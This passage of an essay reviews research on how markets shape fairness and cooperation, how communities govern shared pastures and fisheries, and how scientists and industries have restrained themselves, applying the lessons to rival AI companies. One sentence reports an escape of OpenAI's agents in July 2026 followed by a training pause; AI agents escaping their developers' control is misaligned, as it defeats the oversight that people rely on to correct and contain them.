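According to a later summary by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, no society played selfishly. People in the communities that traded least offered about a quarter of the money on average, while people in the most market-dependent communities, such as one in rural Missouri, offered about half.

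The longer report on the first study, *Economic Man in Cross-Cultural Perspective* (Henrich, Boyd and colleagues, 2001), found that groups whose members cooperated more in everyday life were often more generous in the games. Players' age, wealth and other individual traits did not explain their choices. People seem to have followed local custom, regardless of how much they themselves traded at market.

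Other researchers raised doubts about the first study, so the team ran a second one with better methods. In *Markets, Religion, Community Size, and the Evolution of Fairness and Punishment* (Henrich, 2010), they measured market integration as the share of a household's calories that it bought, and added a game in which an onlooker can pay to take money away from a stingy player. People in communities that bought more of their food made more equal offers in all three games, even after the team controlled for income, wealth, education, household size, sex, age, religion and community size.

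Religion was the only other factor consistently linked to offers. Christians and Muslims offered more than followers of local religions, perhaps because their faiths teach that God cares how people treat strangers. People in larger communities were more willing to pay to punish low offers. Gossip may be enough to make people behave fairly in a village of 50 but not in a town of 5,000.

*Economic and evolutionary hypotheses for cross-population variation in parochialism*, a review of why some peoples favour their own group more than others do, counts 24 societies across the two projects. With so few societies, it is hard to separate the effect of trade from the effects of everything that comes with it. Rural Missouri, the only community in the sample from a fully market-based society, has courts, police and compulsory schools as well as supermarkets. The review *Market interactions, trust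 and reciprocity* reports that one of the field researchers, Tracer, found only weak support for the link in Papua New Guinea.

Henrich argues that the games measure "market norms", meaning how people behave in brief cash dealings with strangers, rather than generosity to family or loyalty to friends. A low offer therefore does not prove that someone is selfish. A forager who keeps three quarters of a day's wage in a game may share it with cousins the same evening.

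### Strangers and neighbours

In Greenland, some villagers hold paid jobs and buy their food, while others in the same village still live largely by hunting, fishing and sharing the catch. To compare them, Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco (2023), in *Market Participation and Moral Decision-Making*, asked 543 people in 13 villages to roll a die in private and report the number. Higher numbers paid more, up to 60 Danish kroner. The researchers could not detect individual lies, but honest reports would average 35 kroner, so widespread cheating would push the average above that.

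In one version of the game, any money the player did not claim went to someone from the same village. In the other versions, it went to an unidentified participant or to nobody. People who worked in hunting, fishing or shipping claimed about 10 kroner less when lying would take money from a fellow villager. For people in other jobs, the difference was less than 1 krone.

In this experiment, people who lived by the market treated fellow villagers about as well as the hunters and fishermen did. But the hunters and fishermen often cheated outsiders, while the people who lived by the market mostly did not.

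The comparison by occupation included only 104 hunters, fishermen and shipping workers. About 70% of them had no more than primary schooling, compared with about 30% of the others, and they were much less likely to have lived in Denmark. Agneman and Chevrot-Bianco concluded from a series of checks that schooling, income, kinship and contact with the outside world did not explain the gap. Comparing people by how much wild food they ate, instead of by their work, gave a similar result.

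An Italian lost-letter experiment supports the same conclusion. In these experiments, researchers leave letters in the street and count how many reach their address, which depends on strangers posting them. Marginal Revolution's *The Invisible Hand Increases Trust, Cooperation, and Universal Moral Action* (2022) quotes the study, by Delia Baldassarri. She found that people returned more letters in areas where market exchange was dominant, and that help for insiders and outsiders rose together.

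Researchers can't run experimental games with past societies, so the economist Benjamin Enke studied their folk tales in *Market exposure and human morality* (2023). He used a catalogue of themes in the folklore of 943 pre-industrial societies. He counted how many of 30 ideas connected with trade or money appeared in each society's stories, then did the same for ideas about helping, trust, moral emotions such as guilt, and universal values.

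A society one standard deviation higher on the trade measure scored about 0.4 standard deviations higher on both trust and universal values. The link also held between societies less than 100 kilometres apart. After Enke controlled for continent and the number of themes on record, the correlation between trade and universal values was 0.22, so trade accounted for only about 5% of the remaining differences.

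A society scores higher on Enke's measure of universal values if its stories use words such as "justice", "fairness" and "tolerance" more often or words such as "family", "homeland" and "obedience" less often, so a higher score does not show whether local loyalty declined. Enke also warns that counting words ignores their context. A tale about a merchant who swindles a trusting farmer mentions both trade and trust, but its moral may be that merchants should not be trusted.

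### Whether trade is the cause

Trade may teach people to be fair. But fair people may also be better at building markets, since people avoid trading with cheats. Something else, such as a religion or a reliable court, may encourage both fairness and trade. The Greenland study makes this last explanation less likely, because people in one village live under the same courts and officials. It provides less evidence on whether honest people are drawn to paid jobs, or whether employers prefer to hire them.

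Enke accepts that markets and morals probably shape each other, so he tried to isolate the effect of markets. Societies were likely to trade more if they lived near old trade routes or in areas with varied vegetation, where herders on a dry plain might have had goods to trade with farmers in a wet valley. A society's moral values are unlikely to have determined whether it settled in such a place. Enke therefore used only the part of each society's trade that these features predicted. The estimated effect on universal values rose from 0.40–0.45 standard deviations to 1.3–1.8.

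Such a large increase calls for caution. Errors in the folklore measure of trade could explain some of it, because they tend to make a real effect look smaller in a simple comparison. But trade routes also carried ideas, including Islam, and Henrich found that Muslims were more generous in the games than followers of local religions. Some of the effect Enke attributes to markets may therefore be due to religion. In his favour, he got very similar results using the variety of vegetation alone, and societies whose stories mentioned legal and political institutions more were less universalist.

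The strongest causal evidence comes from *Market Exposure, Civic Values, and Rules* (Rustagi 2024), which studies the Arsi Oromo of Ethiopia, a herding people who had no trading towns until the late nineteenth century. King Menelik, later emperor, then conquered them and built military camps on ground that was easy to defend. The Arsi Oromo could trade with the soldiers and their families, and the camps became markets after Menelik's death. A family's distance from a market today therefore depends mostly on Menelik's military needs rather than on whether its ancestors were honest or good at business.

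Rustagi had 720 people play a cooperation game like the one in the Valencia experiment, but only once and with a stake of 6 birr, about a day's wage. For each birr in the joint pot, each of the two players received 0.75 birr. Players also stated how much they would give in response to each amount the other might give. Based on these answers, about 47% were clearly conditional cooperators.

Rustagi then compared people of the same clan who used the same market but lived anywhere from one to five hours' walk away. Each extra hour lowered the share of conditional cooperators by about 11 percentage points. People further away also expected less of their partners. Outside the game, they spent five or six fewer hours a month patrolling the forest their group managed together, compared with an average of 28.

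The patrolling figures could instead reflect outside demand for wood, since a group near a market may face more outsiders who want its wood. That would not explain why people gave more in an anonymous one-round game. Migration does not seem to explain the results either. Village elders recalled that only 1.4% of household heads had moved away in the past sixty years, and those had gone to large cities rather than to groups nearer a market.

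### Why cattle markets had an effect

People at the Arsi markets trade mainly livestock, and a buyer cannot easily tell whether a cow is ill. People who live far from a market sell to neighbours, whom they will meet again at weddings and funerals, so they stay honest for fear of a bad reputation. At the market, thousands of strangers trade for a few hours and then go home. When Rustagi asked villagers what they would say to a man who had sold them a sick cow, some laughed at the idea of finding him again.

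Rustagi argues that people near markets developed a norm of honest dealing because reputation could not keep traders honest. If he is right, this reverses Smith's argument, because the villagers who rely on reputation trade least and cooperate less with strangers. Reputation still matters at the market, though. The Oromo announce their clan when they meet, so a buyer who cannot find the person who cheated him can still hold that person's clan responsible. Clan loyalty therefore persists and supports trade with strangers.

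Two checks support this explanation. Each market runs for two days a week, with livestock on the first day and goods such as boots, candles and honey on the second. People who went more often on the livestock day were more cooperative, but those who went more often on the second day were not. Living closer to a different set of markets, which sold mostly goods that are easy to inspect, made people richer but no more cooperative. Greater wealth and more trips to town therefore do not seem to explain the greater cooperation.

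Trade did not improve people's conduct in general, and it had no measurable effect when buyers could judge the goods for themselves. AI models are more like cattle than candles, because customers can rarely check how safe a model is. However, customers of an AI company can easily find the seller again.

The evidence comes from three markets and one ethnic group, though Henrich mentions similar findings by Maarten Voors and his team in Burundi. In Zambia, Khadjavi (2017) found that small farmers who had worked on large commercial farms were more cooperative, and so were villages nearer to such farms. He thought contact with market-oriented farming was probably the reason, but the large farms may have hired people who were already more cooperative.

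A randomised trial in the Democratic Republic of the Congo could settle more. In *Markets and the Making of 'Modern' Sensibilities*, Jaravel, Ngoma and colleagues (2022) planned to study randomly chosen villages where a charity offers people a weekly motorbike taxi to the largest market in the city of Kananga. Other villages get a ride to the city and an invitation to a church group, which should help separate the effects of markets and religion. The abstract for a January 2026 talk, in the American Economic Association's *Politics, Culture, and Values* (2026), describes the design but gives no results.

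Even a clear result from Congo might not hold in rich countries. *Markets and Morality*, a study that randomly assigned workers to different market conditions, found opposite effects on their commitment to moral rules in poorer and richer countries.

### Fair dealing and restraint between rivals

Fairness to strangers can conflict with loyalty to a group. Henrich points out that market norms require people to pass up a chance to help a friend if it means cheating a stranger. A shopkeeper who gives his cousin the best meat and sells the rest to strangers at full price helps his family at his customers' expense. Polanyi's Indian villagers relied on group loyalty to keep a common store of grain, and a society could in principle gain honest shopkeepers while losing such a store. The studies from Greenland and Italy found no such loss, but they measured honesty and small favours, not willingness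 to feed a neighbour through a famine.

The ultimatum and dictator games don't test the kind of cooperation that a safety pact between rival firms requires. In the games, one person shares a gift of money with another, and no competitor gains ground. Under a safety pact, a firm gives up sales or a lead for as long as its rivals do the same. Firms that treat customers honestly may still fail to show this restraint, just as two honest fishmongers may overfish the lake they share.

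Rustagi's conditional cooperators are the closest parallel to governing transformative technology, since they hold back if others do. They also agreed to keep their animals out of the forest for part of the year, and groups near markets banned grazing for longer. But a typical group had only 26 households, which shared a forest and were not racing each other for a prize. In the Valencia experiment, competing directly against each other made people less cooperative with their rivals afterwards.

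These comparisons also cannot explain why one AI company is more cautious than another, because the frontier developers all operate in economies near the top of Henrich's scale, where people buy almost everything they eat.

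## Field studies of shared resources

People who share a pasture or a fishing ground compete for the same grass or fish, and their living depends on the outcome. This makes them more like rival AI companies than two strangers dividing a day's wage in a game are. Some of their agreements have lasted for centuries. Researchers have studied what happened to such agreements when roads, traders and distant buyers arrived.

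### The open pasture and the village meadow

The American ecologist Garrett Hardin gave the problem its best-known form in *The Tragedy of the Commons* (1968). He imagined a pasture open to all, where a herder who adds a cow keeps the whole profit but shares the damage to the grass with everyone else who uses the pasture. Every herder therefore keeps adding cows until the pasture is ruined. Hardin thought only coercion makes people behave responsibly, and he proposed "mutual coercion mutually agreed upon", comparing it to the laws against robbing banks. Many readers concluded that the state or a private owner had to take over shared resources.

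In *Governing the Commons*, Ostrom (1990) rewrote Hardin's story as a prisoner's dilemma. If two herders both limit their herds, each earns 10. If neither does, both earn nothing. If only one does, he loses 1 and the other earns 11. The prisoners in the original dilemma are trapped because the prosecutor keeps them apart, but herders can talk to each other and change the rules.

For example, they could hire a neighbour to fine anyone who overgrazes. With a fine of 2, a herder who cheats while the other holds back earns 9, compared with 10 if he also holds back. If the other cheats, he loses 2 by cheating and 1 by holding back. Neither has a reason to cheat, and both are better off than before as long as the neighbour charges each of them less than 10.

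Ostrom's best-known case is Törbel, a Swiss mountain village of about 600 people. Families own their fields and hay meadows but share the high summer pastures and the forest. In 1483 the residents signed articles to regulate the shared land, and a foreigner who bought a plot in the village gained no right to use the commons. A 1517 rule forbade anyone to send more cows up the mountain than they could feed over the winter. This limited each family's herd by its own hay supply and stopped people from buying cattle in spring, fattening them free on the common grass and selling them in autumn.

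The rule is easy to enforce. Herdsmen count the cows as soon as they reach the mountain, because each family's share of the summer's cheese depends on how many it sent. A local official fines cheats and keeps half the money. The anthropologist Robert Netting, who did the fieldwork in Törbel, argued that Hardin had described something that never existed there. In *Unequal Commoners and Uncommon Equity*, Netting (1993) points out that European village pastures were never open to everyone and lasted for centuries without apparent damage.

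The fishermen of Alanya in Turkey found another cheap way to watch each other. About 100 of them had been fighting over the best places to set their nets, and after more than ten years of trial and error they settled on a lottery. Each September every boat draws a numbered place, and each day it moves one place along, so everyone gets the good places equally often. A boat that takes a good place out of turn will meet the crew whose turn it is, and that crew has good reason to defend the place, so the fishermen don't have to pay a guard.

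### Ostrom's eight principles

Ostrom compared the arrangements that had lasted with others that had failed. The successful groups had very different rules, so she looked for what the rules had in common and proposed eight design principles. She called the list speculative. Cox, Arnold and Villamayor Tomás (2010), in *A Review of Design Principles for Community-based Natural Resource Management*, tested the list against 91 studies. They split each of three principles in two and recorded whether each principle was present in 77 cases of success or failure. Many studies did not mention every principle, so the totals in the table differ.

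| Principle | Successful cases that had it | Failed cases that had it |
|---|---|---|
| It is clear who may use the resource | 31 of 33 | 8 of 30 |
| It is clear where the resource begins and ends | 22 of 26 | 9 of 16 |
| The rules suit local conditions | 20 of 20 | 5 of 10 |
| Users' benefits are in proportion to what they contribute | 11 of 12 | 1 of 10 |
| Most users can help to change the rules | 20 of 26 | 7 of 23 |
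| Someone checks on the users and the resource | 32 of 35 | 10 of 28 |
| The people who check are users or answer to them | 27 of 29 | 1 of 9 |
| Penalties start small and grow with the offence | 13 of 17 | 7 of 19 |
| Users can settle disputes quickly and cheaply | 26 of 28 | 8 of 14 |
| The government lets users make their own rules | 28 of 31 | 13 of 20 |
| Larger systems have several layers of organisation | 27 of 31 | 13 of 20 |

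The clearest difference between successes and failures is whom the monitors answer to. Ten of the 28 failures had monitors, but the monitors answered to the users in only one of the nine failures where the researchers could tell. In Nepal, for example, villagers in one forest hired and supervised their own guards, while in another the local authorities paid the guards and people cut too much wood. A tolerant government seems to matter much less, since 13 of 20 failed groups had one too.

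The figures probably make the principles look somewhat more effective than they are. Researchers may look harder for good rules in places that are doing well, and the figures cannot show whether the rules caused the success. In a study of 95 Indian forest groups, for instance, the forests with guards were in worse condition, probably because villagers hire guards once a forest is in trouble. However, studies that never mentioned Ostrom's principles supported them about as well as studies that set out to test them, so her influence on other researchers doesn't seem to explain the pattern.

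Critics think the list makes communities sound more orderly than they are. Herders in the African Sahel negotiate access to each other's land from season to season, and a fixed boundary would harm them. Villagers in one district of Zimbabwe would rather spend longer reaching agreement than punish each other. Boundaries can also be unjust. In several Swiss regions, poorer residents had little or no right to use the common land.

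In many models of AI races, including the example of two firms that play every year, firms stay careful because one breach would end cooperation forever. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, Ostrom (2009) reported that she and her colleagues had not found a single group that punished cheats this way. Real groups fined the offender a little and carried on. Ostrom thought that modest penalties work because an occasional fine reassures conditional cooperators that others are keeping the rule.

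She also tested in a laboratory whether talking helps people share a resource. Eight people earned the most as a group if they put a total of 36 tokens into the resource. Game theory predicted that selfish players would put in 64, and strangers who could not communicate put in even more. When the researchers let players talk face to face, they put in less and earned more, although nobody could enforce their promises.

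### When buyers arrive

Mawelle, a fishing village in southern Sri Lanka, shows how a good arrangement can break down. The villagers caught anchovies with nets half a mile long, hauled in from a beach with room for only two nets at a time. The owners took turns in a fixed order, giving each a fair chance at the best hours and the best side of the bay. The anthropologist Paul Alexander, whose account Ostrom used, spent two years there and never saw a dispute about whose turn it was, although there were three murders in the village in that time.

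The order of turns did not limit the number of nets. Each net had eight shares, so with 20 nets one share brought in 1/160 of the catch. If a man's two sons split his share, each would get 1/320. But if one of them joined in building another net, there would be 168 shares and each son would get 1/168, nearly twice as much. When the extra net adds no fish to the total, their gain comes entirely from the other owners.

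In 1933 the village had 32 nets. Then a new road linked it to the towns, an ice factory opened nearby, and between 1938 and 1941 the price of fish rose fourfold. By 1945 there were 71 nets, and by 1966 there were 108. In 1971 the average net went into the water seven times. A family with one share now missed the short rich season in two years out of three, and many sold out to businessmen who owned shares in several nets and hired labourers to pull them.

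The fishermen understood what was happening and repeatedly petitioned officials to enforce a legal limit on nets. In 1946 one official agreed to cap them at 77, but entrepreneurs with political friends won exceptions. When the older owners tried to keep out 24 new nets by restarting the cycle before the newcomers' turn, a brawl broke out at sea, and armed police stayed for weeks to make sure the new nets went in.

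Ostrom blamed the government, which would neither enforce the limit nor let the villagers enforce it. Her explanation is convincing but incomplete. Villages closer to the markets had lost their shared arrangements earlier, and population growth had begun to increase the number of nets before prices rose. The market made each extra net more profitable, and the government removed the only means of stopping it. Competitive pressure and a legal barrier together caused the damage, and nothing in the account suggests that motives changed.

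Distant demand can also lead people to deplete a resource before anyone has made a rule to protect it. Berkes, Hughes and colleagues (2006), in *Globalization, roving bandits, and marine resources*, warned that fishing fleets can deplete a stock faster than regulators can respond. The phrase "roving bandits" comes from Mancur Olson. A bandit who stays in one valley has a reason to leave the farmers enough seed for next year, while one who moves on takes everything. Japanese sushi restaurants began buying sea urchins from Maine in the mid-1980s. Eilperin (2006), in *Fisheries being plundered, researchers say*, reported that the catch peaked in 1993 and then fell steeply. Maine later began managing the urchins jointly with fishermen, but too late to save the urchins.

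Berkes and colleagues concluded that rules must exist before a resource is in danger. A passage of their paper, reproduced in the blog post *Marine resources and property rights* (2006), says that a small stock may vanish before anyone notices a problem. Maine's lobster fishermen, who already belonged to close-knit local groups, have looked after their catch far better than the urchin divers did. Southern California's urchin fishery also supplied a distant market, beginning in the early 1970s as a free-for-all selling to Japan, but Resilience's *In novel approach to fisheries, fishermen manage the catch* (2011) describes it as part of a growing movement of fishermen who manage their own catch. It adds that success depends heavily on a strong leader.

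A few famous cases can mislead, so it helps to compare many places. In 2016 the social scientist Joshua Cinner and colleagues published a study of fish stocks on about 2,500 coral reefs around the world. They measured a market's influence on a reef by dividing the market's population by the square of the travel time to it, so doubling the travel time cuts the influence to a quarter. Reefs under stronger market influence had fewer fish, and this influence was one of the best predictors of a reef's condition.

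The researchers then looked for reefs that had many more fish than expected given their markets, populations and natural conditions. They found 15 of these "bright spots" and 35 "dark spots", which had far fewer fish than expected. Some bright spots had many people living nearby and fishing heavily. Bright spots tended to be places where local people helped manage the reef, depended heavily on it, and kept customs such as closing an area temporarily or reserving it for one community.

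Those customs are old in the Pacific. Johannes (1978) explained that islanders who got about 90% of their animal protein from a narrow band of reef could see that their fish were limited, whereas Europeans thought of the sea as almost inexhaustible. He attributed the decline of island conservation partly to the arrival of a money economy and partly to colonial rule, which weakened the chiefs who had enforced the customs. Fifteen bright spots are too few to prove that customs can withstand market pressure, and deep water nearby, where fish can escape, also seems to have helped. Still, the bright spots suggest that a community can sell its fish and keep limiting its catch.

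Ethiopia's forest groups provide evidence that markets can even help cooperation. Before his work on distance to market, Rustagi studied 49 groups in the same region with the economists Stefanie Engel and Michael Kosfeld. They used a cooperation game to count the conditional cooperators in each group, and measured the state of its forest. Groups with more conditional cooperators had healthier forests, and conditional cooperators spent more time on patrol, which is unpaid and tiring. Rustagi later found more conditional cooperators near the cattle markets, so trade seems to have increased the number of people who do the monitoring.

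However, the Arsi Oromo sell cattle at those markets, while the resource they share is the forest. In Mawelle the villagers sold the resource they shared, so a higher price gave every owner a reason to take more of it. A market may therefore both build trust and strain a commons, and which effect is larger probably depends on whether people sell the shared resource itself. Until the mid-nineteenth century, some Swiss communities barred their members from reselling timber or charcoal from the common forest and let them trade grazing rights only with each other.

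### Rules and payments from outside

A government that sees a village overusing its forest may impose a limit or offer money. In the late 1990s the economists Juan-Camilo Cardenas, John Stranlund and Cleve Willis tested a limit in three Colombian villages. Groups of villagers played a game in which each person chose how much time to spend gathering firewood. Gathering more earned a player more but made the water worse for the whole group, as happens in real life when soil from bare slopes washes into streams.

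Some groups received a government-style quota, with a small chance of inspection and a fine, which standard economic theory predicts should help. Other groups had no quota but could talk between rounds. The groups with the quota held back at first but gradually became more self-interested, and they ended up doing worse than the groups that talked. The villagers with the quota seem to have started considering their chances of being caught instead of the good of the group.

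Törbel has fines too, but the villagers voted for them, and the inspector answers to the villagers. The Colombian experiment is therefore evidence against weak rules imposed by outsiders, but perhaps not against strong ones. It also fits Ostrom's argument that the state can crowd out citizenship.

Evidence on payments is more mixed. Rode, Gómez-Baggethun and Krause (2013), in *Economic incentives for biodiversity conservation*, found 16 studies in rural communities that tested whether rewards, fines or taxes meant to protect nature changed people's motives. Some found crowding out and others crowding in. Rode and colleagues judged the evidence inconclusive, partly because few researchers had measured how much people cared about nature before the incentives began. Without that baseline, researchers can't tell whether a payment made people care less or they had cared little to begin with.

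They also describe how a penalty can raise voluntary effort in a commons. A fine that restrains the most selfish users lets conditional cooperators limit their own use, as they already wanted to. This is close to Ostrom's view of small penalties, and it would explain why an outside rule can work when it is strong enough to change the worst offenders' behavior.

The largest test of payments was fairly encouraging. In an experiment published in 2018, the political scientist Krister Andersson and colleagues had about 1,200 forest users in five developing countries play a game about cutting trees, and paid some groups for keeping their total low. The payments reduced cutting. Cooperation did not collapse when they ended, although one worry had been that people would end up cooperating less than before, as the Haifa parents did. The game lasted hours rather than years, so it cannot rule out a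 slower change, but the result weakens the claim that money reliably ruins a community's willingness to conserve.

### Ostrom's conditions and frontier AI

Ostrom studied pastures, forests, fisheries and canals, so her conditions can only suggest where an agreement among AI companies would be strong or weak. Its most obvious strength is that only a handful of companies build the most capable models, so each would notice if another dropped out, and their leaders can meet in one room. The companies also cannot escape a disaster they cause by moving elsewhere, as a fishing fleet can after emptying a bay, although their investors can sell their shares.

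Ostrom listed six features that make users likely to agree on better rules, and she ranked a small, stable membership last. The features she ranked higher include a shared belief that everyone will suffer without a new rule, a rule that affects members in similar ways, and members who place a high value on the future. AI companies disagree about the danger, and a slowdown would affect them unequally because it would keep the leader ahead. California water users had a similar difficulty. Ostrom notes that a well-placed city in one groundwater basin had little to gain from limits on pumping because its wells would outlast everyone else's.

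AI development largely lacks clear boundaries. Törbel could refuse a stranger's cows, but AI companies have no right to keep out a newcomer with enough money, engineers and computer chips, or a rival in another country. If they hold back and newcomers do not, they will be in the same position as the Mawelle owners when the new nets arrived. Shutting newcomers out would solve this, but cartels do the same thing. Measuring computing power may be the closest equivalent to counting cows, since the largest training runs need huge data centres that are hard to hide. But a company can also improve its models with better methods, which outsiders cannot measure.

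An AI disaster would also harm people who had no part in making the rules. Villagers in Törbel had good reason to set a strict enough grazing limit, because overgrazing the mountain damaged their own pasture. AI developers would bear only part of the harm from a disaster, so they might set too loose a limit even if they met all of Ostrom's other conditions.

Mutual monitoring is possible but weak. Rivals can test a model once it is on sale, so a company that broke a promise about a released product would soon be found out. But outsiders can't see most of what happens before release, when the riskiest training takes place. Alanya's fishermen caught cheats because cheating meant fishing in someone else's spot, in plain view. AI companies would have to make their work visible deliberately, for instance by letting outside evaluators into their laboratories. Monitors who answer to the users did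 very well in the review by Cox and colleagues, so it probably matters that the companies trust the inspectors. The public also has reason to want inspectors who answer to it.

Graduated sanctions are the condition AI companies most clearly lack. A village can fine a cheat a few francs and let him stay. An AI company that suspects a rival of cheating can complain in public or speed up its own work, but it has few options in between. Speeding up punishes everyone, much like the all-or-nothing threat that Ostrom's groups never used. Companies could agree in advance on smaller penalties, such as a payment into a safety research fund or loss of access to shared test results. But a joint penalty against a competitor would risk the kind of lawsuit that four subscribers brought in September 2026, so the companies also lack the freedom most successful commons had to make their own rules.

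Time may matter more than any of these. Alanya's fishermen needed more than a decade to work out a rota for about 100 boats, and Törbel has been adjusting its rules for over five hundred years. Ostrom warned in 1990 that outside change can come too fast for a group to adapt. Amodei's forecast left six to twelve months before serious danger. A group that lacks inspectors and penalties can invent them, try them out and repair them, but only if change is slow enough to allow several attempts.

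Ostrom expected groups to accept new limits after a run of bad years, and she cited research suggesting that herders who milk their animals every day notice a failing pasture sooner than those who raise them for meat. A group can therefore learn from small failures that show up quickly, while it can still recover. AI has had such failures, including the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, after which the company paused its training. But a model that behaves well in tests may give no early warning, and nobody can learn from a disaster that ends the industry or does worse.

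Speed also makes the future count for less. Villagers keep their word partly because they expect their grandchildren to farm the same plots, and a company that thinks this year's race will settle everything has no such reason. Slowing down would therefore give safety researchers extra months and give rivals time to build the checks and penalties that a lasting agreement depends on. Extra time would not be enough without some authority to use it. The Mawelle owners, for example, saw the danger by 1940 and were still trying to stop new nets in 1966.

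## Histories of scientists and industries that restrained themselves

Unlike villagers who share a pasture, scientists competing for the same discovery may not know each other or even live on the same continent. Still, in July 1974 a few American biologists persuaded laboratories around the world to stop certain experiments. Companies have also tried to restrain themselves, usually after an accident frightened the public. Besides the biologists' pause, the best-documented attempts come from the chemical, nuclear power and made-to-order DNA industries.

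### The pause in genetic engineering

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They copied this recombinant DNA in bacteria, often *E. coli*, which lives in the human gut. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student at Stanford University, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from a virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned her supervisor, Paul Berg, to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted other scientists and postponed the experiment.

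By 1974 the technique had become much easier, and a committee led by Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria an antibiotic resistance or an ability to make toxins that they did not already have. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that could copy itself. For other animal DNA, the letter asked scientists only to think carefully first. The list was short partly for tactical reasons. *The Asilomar Conference* (Grace, 2015) quotes committee member David Baltimore, who recalled that people would accept the obvious cases but that agreement on a longer list would have been much harder to get.

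Any laboratory with the right enzymes could have ignored the letter, and nobody inspected laboratories to check. Yet Grace found that everyone complied, including scientists who thought the pause was a mistake. Compliance was easier because the field was small, its most famous members had signed, and a conference would soon decide what happened next. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) did not enforce the pause, but it supplied over 90% of the research money, by Baltimore's estimate, and few biologists could risk annoying it.

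In February 1975 about 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California. They were mostly American scientists, with some people from companies and government and 16 journalists (Cobb, 2025, *Money and murder*). *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes specialists who suspected each other of trying to restrict everyone's work but their own. On the last evening a law professor, Roger Dworkin, told them that they might be liable for any harm and that the US labour secretary might gain authority over their laboratories. The next morning the participants approved a plan that matched the precautions to the danger of each experiment. Four or five people voted against it, including James Watson, who had co-discovered DNA's structure and had signed the letter calling for the pause.

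The following day an NIH committee adopted the plan as interim rules for federally funded laboratories. The purely voluntary period therefore lasted about seven months, after which American scientists who broke the rules risked their grants.

### What money did to the agreement

*Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Stanford applied to patent the basic technique in November 1974, during the pause. The application named Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had both signed the letter. The letter had not asked anyone to give up patents, but Stanford officials worried about how it would look for the university to advise others to go slowly while claiming ownership of the method.

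The patent also left out Mertz, although she had discovered that one enzyme leaves DNA with "sticky" ends that join easily. A scientist who had worked with Cohen and Boyer argued that she belonged among the inventors. Mertz had put off her most promising experiment for safety reasons, and others did similar work with different DNA. It is hard to know whether she would have shared the patent if she had gone ahead, but the case shows that researchers who delay work for safety risk losing credit to others.

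Boyer co-founded the company Genentech in April 1976, and several groups raced to copy the gene for insulin. In early 1977 a laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, used a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had approved but not yet certified. This seems to have been a mistake, but Yi reports that the scientists learned of it on 4 February and went on studying the copied genes for some weeks before destroying them. A visitor who worked in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that it seemed "almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

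Genentech won the race to make human insulin without breaking the NIH's rules. The strictest precautions applied to natural human DNA, which might carry unknown viruses, so Boyer commissioned chemists to build an artificial insulin gene. The artificial gene avoided both the precautions and the danger they were meant to prevent. In this case, competition under a rule that targeted the actual danger pushed a company towards a safer method.

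Berg came to think that an agreement like the one at Asilomar would be much harder to reach again. In *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, Berg (2004) argued that economic self-interest and ethical or religious conflict now complicate most disputes about science, and he gave more weight to the ethical conflicts. In 2008 he wrote more bluntly about business, saying that once corporate scientists dominate a field "it will simply be too late" (quoted in Grace). He had also told Rose (2001), in *Interview with Professor Paul Berg*, that scientists had become more guarded because they now asked whether they could patent their work. He estimated that Stanford had earned more than $100 million from the recombinant DNA patents.

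However, Berg also said that companies followed the Asilomar rules more strictly than almost any university, although nobody required them to. They could afford secure laboratories, and they feared their neighbours would picket them if word got out that they had ignored the rules. Most were also years behind the universities and had little to give up in 1974. The known breach was at a university that was racing for a commercial prize. The race seems to have mattered more than whether the laboratory belonged to a company, and Berg's warning applies better to making an agreement than to keeping one.

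The feared epidemics never came. The NIH began to relax its rules in late 1978, and Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of such experiments without any documented harm to public health. So nobody knows whether the agreement would have held if the experiments had proved both dangerous and profitable. Attempts in Congress to ban the research had helped to bring the scientists together, and Berg thought that Genentech's success also ended those attempts, because politicians did not want to prohibit a valuable new industry.

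### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The share of Americans with a favourable view of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990, and most people polled did not distinguish one chemical company from another. An accident at a careless company therefore also reduced public trust in careful ones. Jennifer Nash found that trade associations impose environmental codes only in industries the public considers untrustworthy or dangerous.

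The Chemical Manufacturers Association launched a programme called Responsible Care in October 1989 and made it a condition of membership. The programme listed more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to keep reducing its waste, for example, but could do so by using less office paper. Each company graded its own progress. A board member described the association's approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist", and the association had expelled no members by the late 1990s.

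Suppose that membership brings a company $6 million in goodwill, and that cleaning up its plants costs $5 million. A company that joins and cleans up gains $1 million, while one that joins and does nothing gains the full $6 million by free riding on the reputation that the first one pays for. The dirtiest companies have the most to gain from membership, so they are especially likely to join, which economists call adverse selection. As the public catches on, the value of membership may fall to $4 million, and then the careful companies lose money by belonging and leave. An inspector who expels companies that do nothing would prevent this by denying them the goodwill.

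In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories have had to file with the government since 1987. They followed about 1,500 companies until 1996, and the number belonging to the programme rose from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of rubbing alcohol, and compared each factory with others of the same size in the same line of business.

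Members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's voluntary programme, were dirtier than similar non-members from the start and did not clean up any faster. In the simplest comparisons they were slower, but this difference disappeared when King and Lenox compared companies before and after joining or leaving, so their study is best read as finding no benefit. Emissions from the whole industry fell by nearly half over the study period. After 1990 non-members cut emissions faster than before while members continued at much the same pace, perhaps because the programme drew public attention to the companies outside it.

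King and Lenox blame free riding and adverse selection, but their evidence for adverse selection is weak. The trade association behind Responsible Care dates back to 1872, and many of the companies that belonged in 1990 had probably joined long before the program existed. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty companies rushed to join later or that clean ones left. The evidence fits free riding better, because members kept the label whether or not they improved, and competition law discouraged the association from punishing those that didn't.

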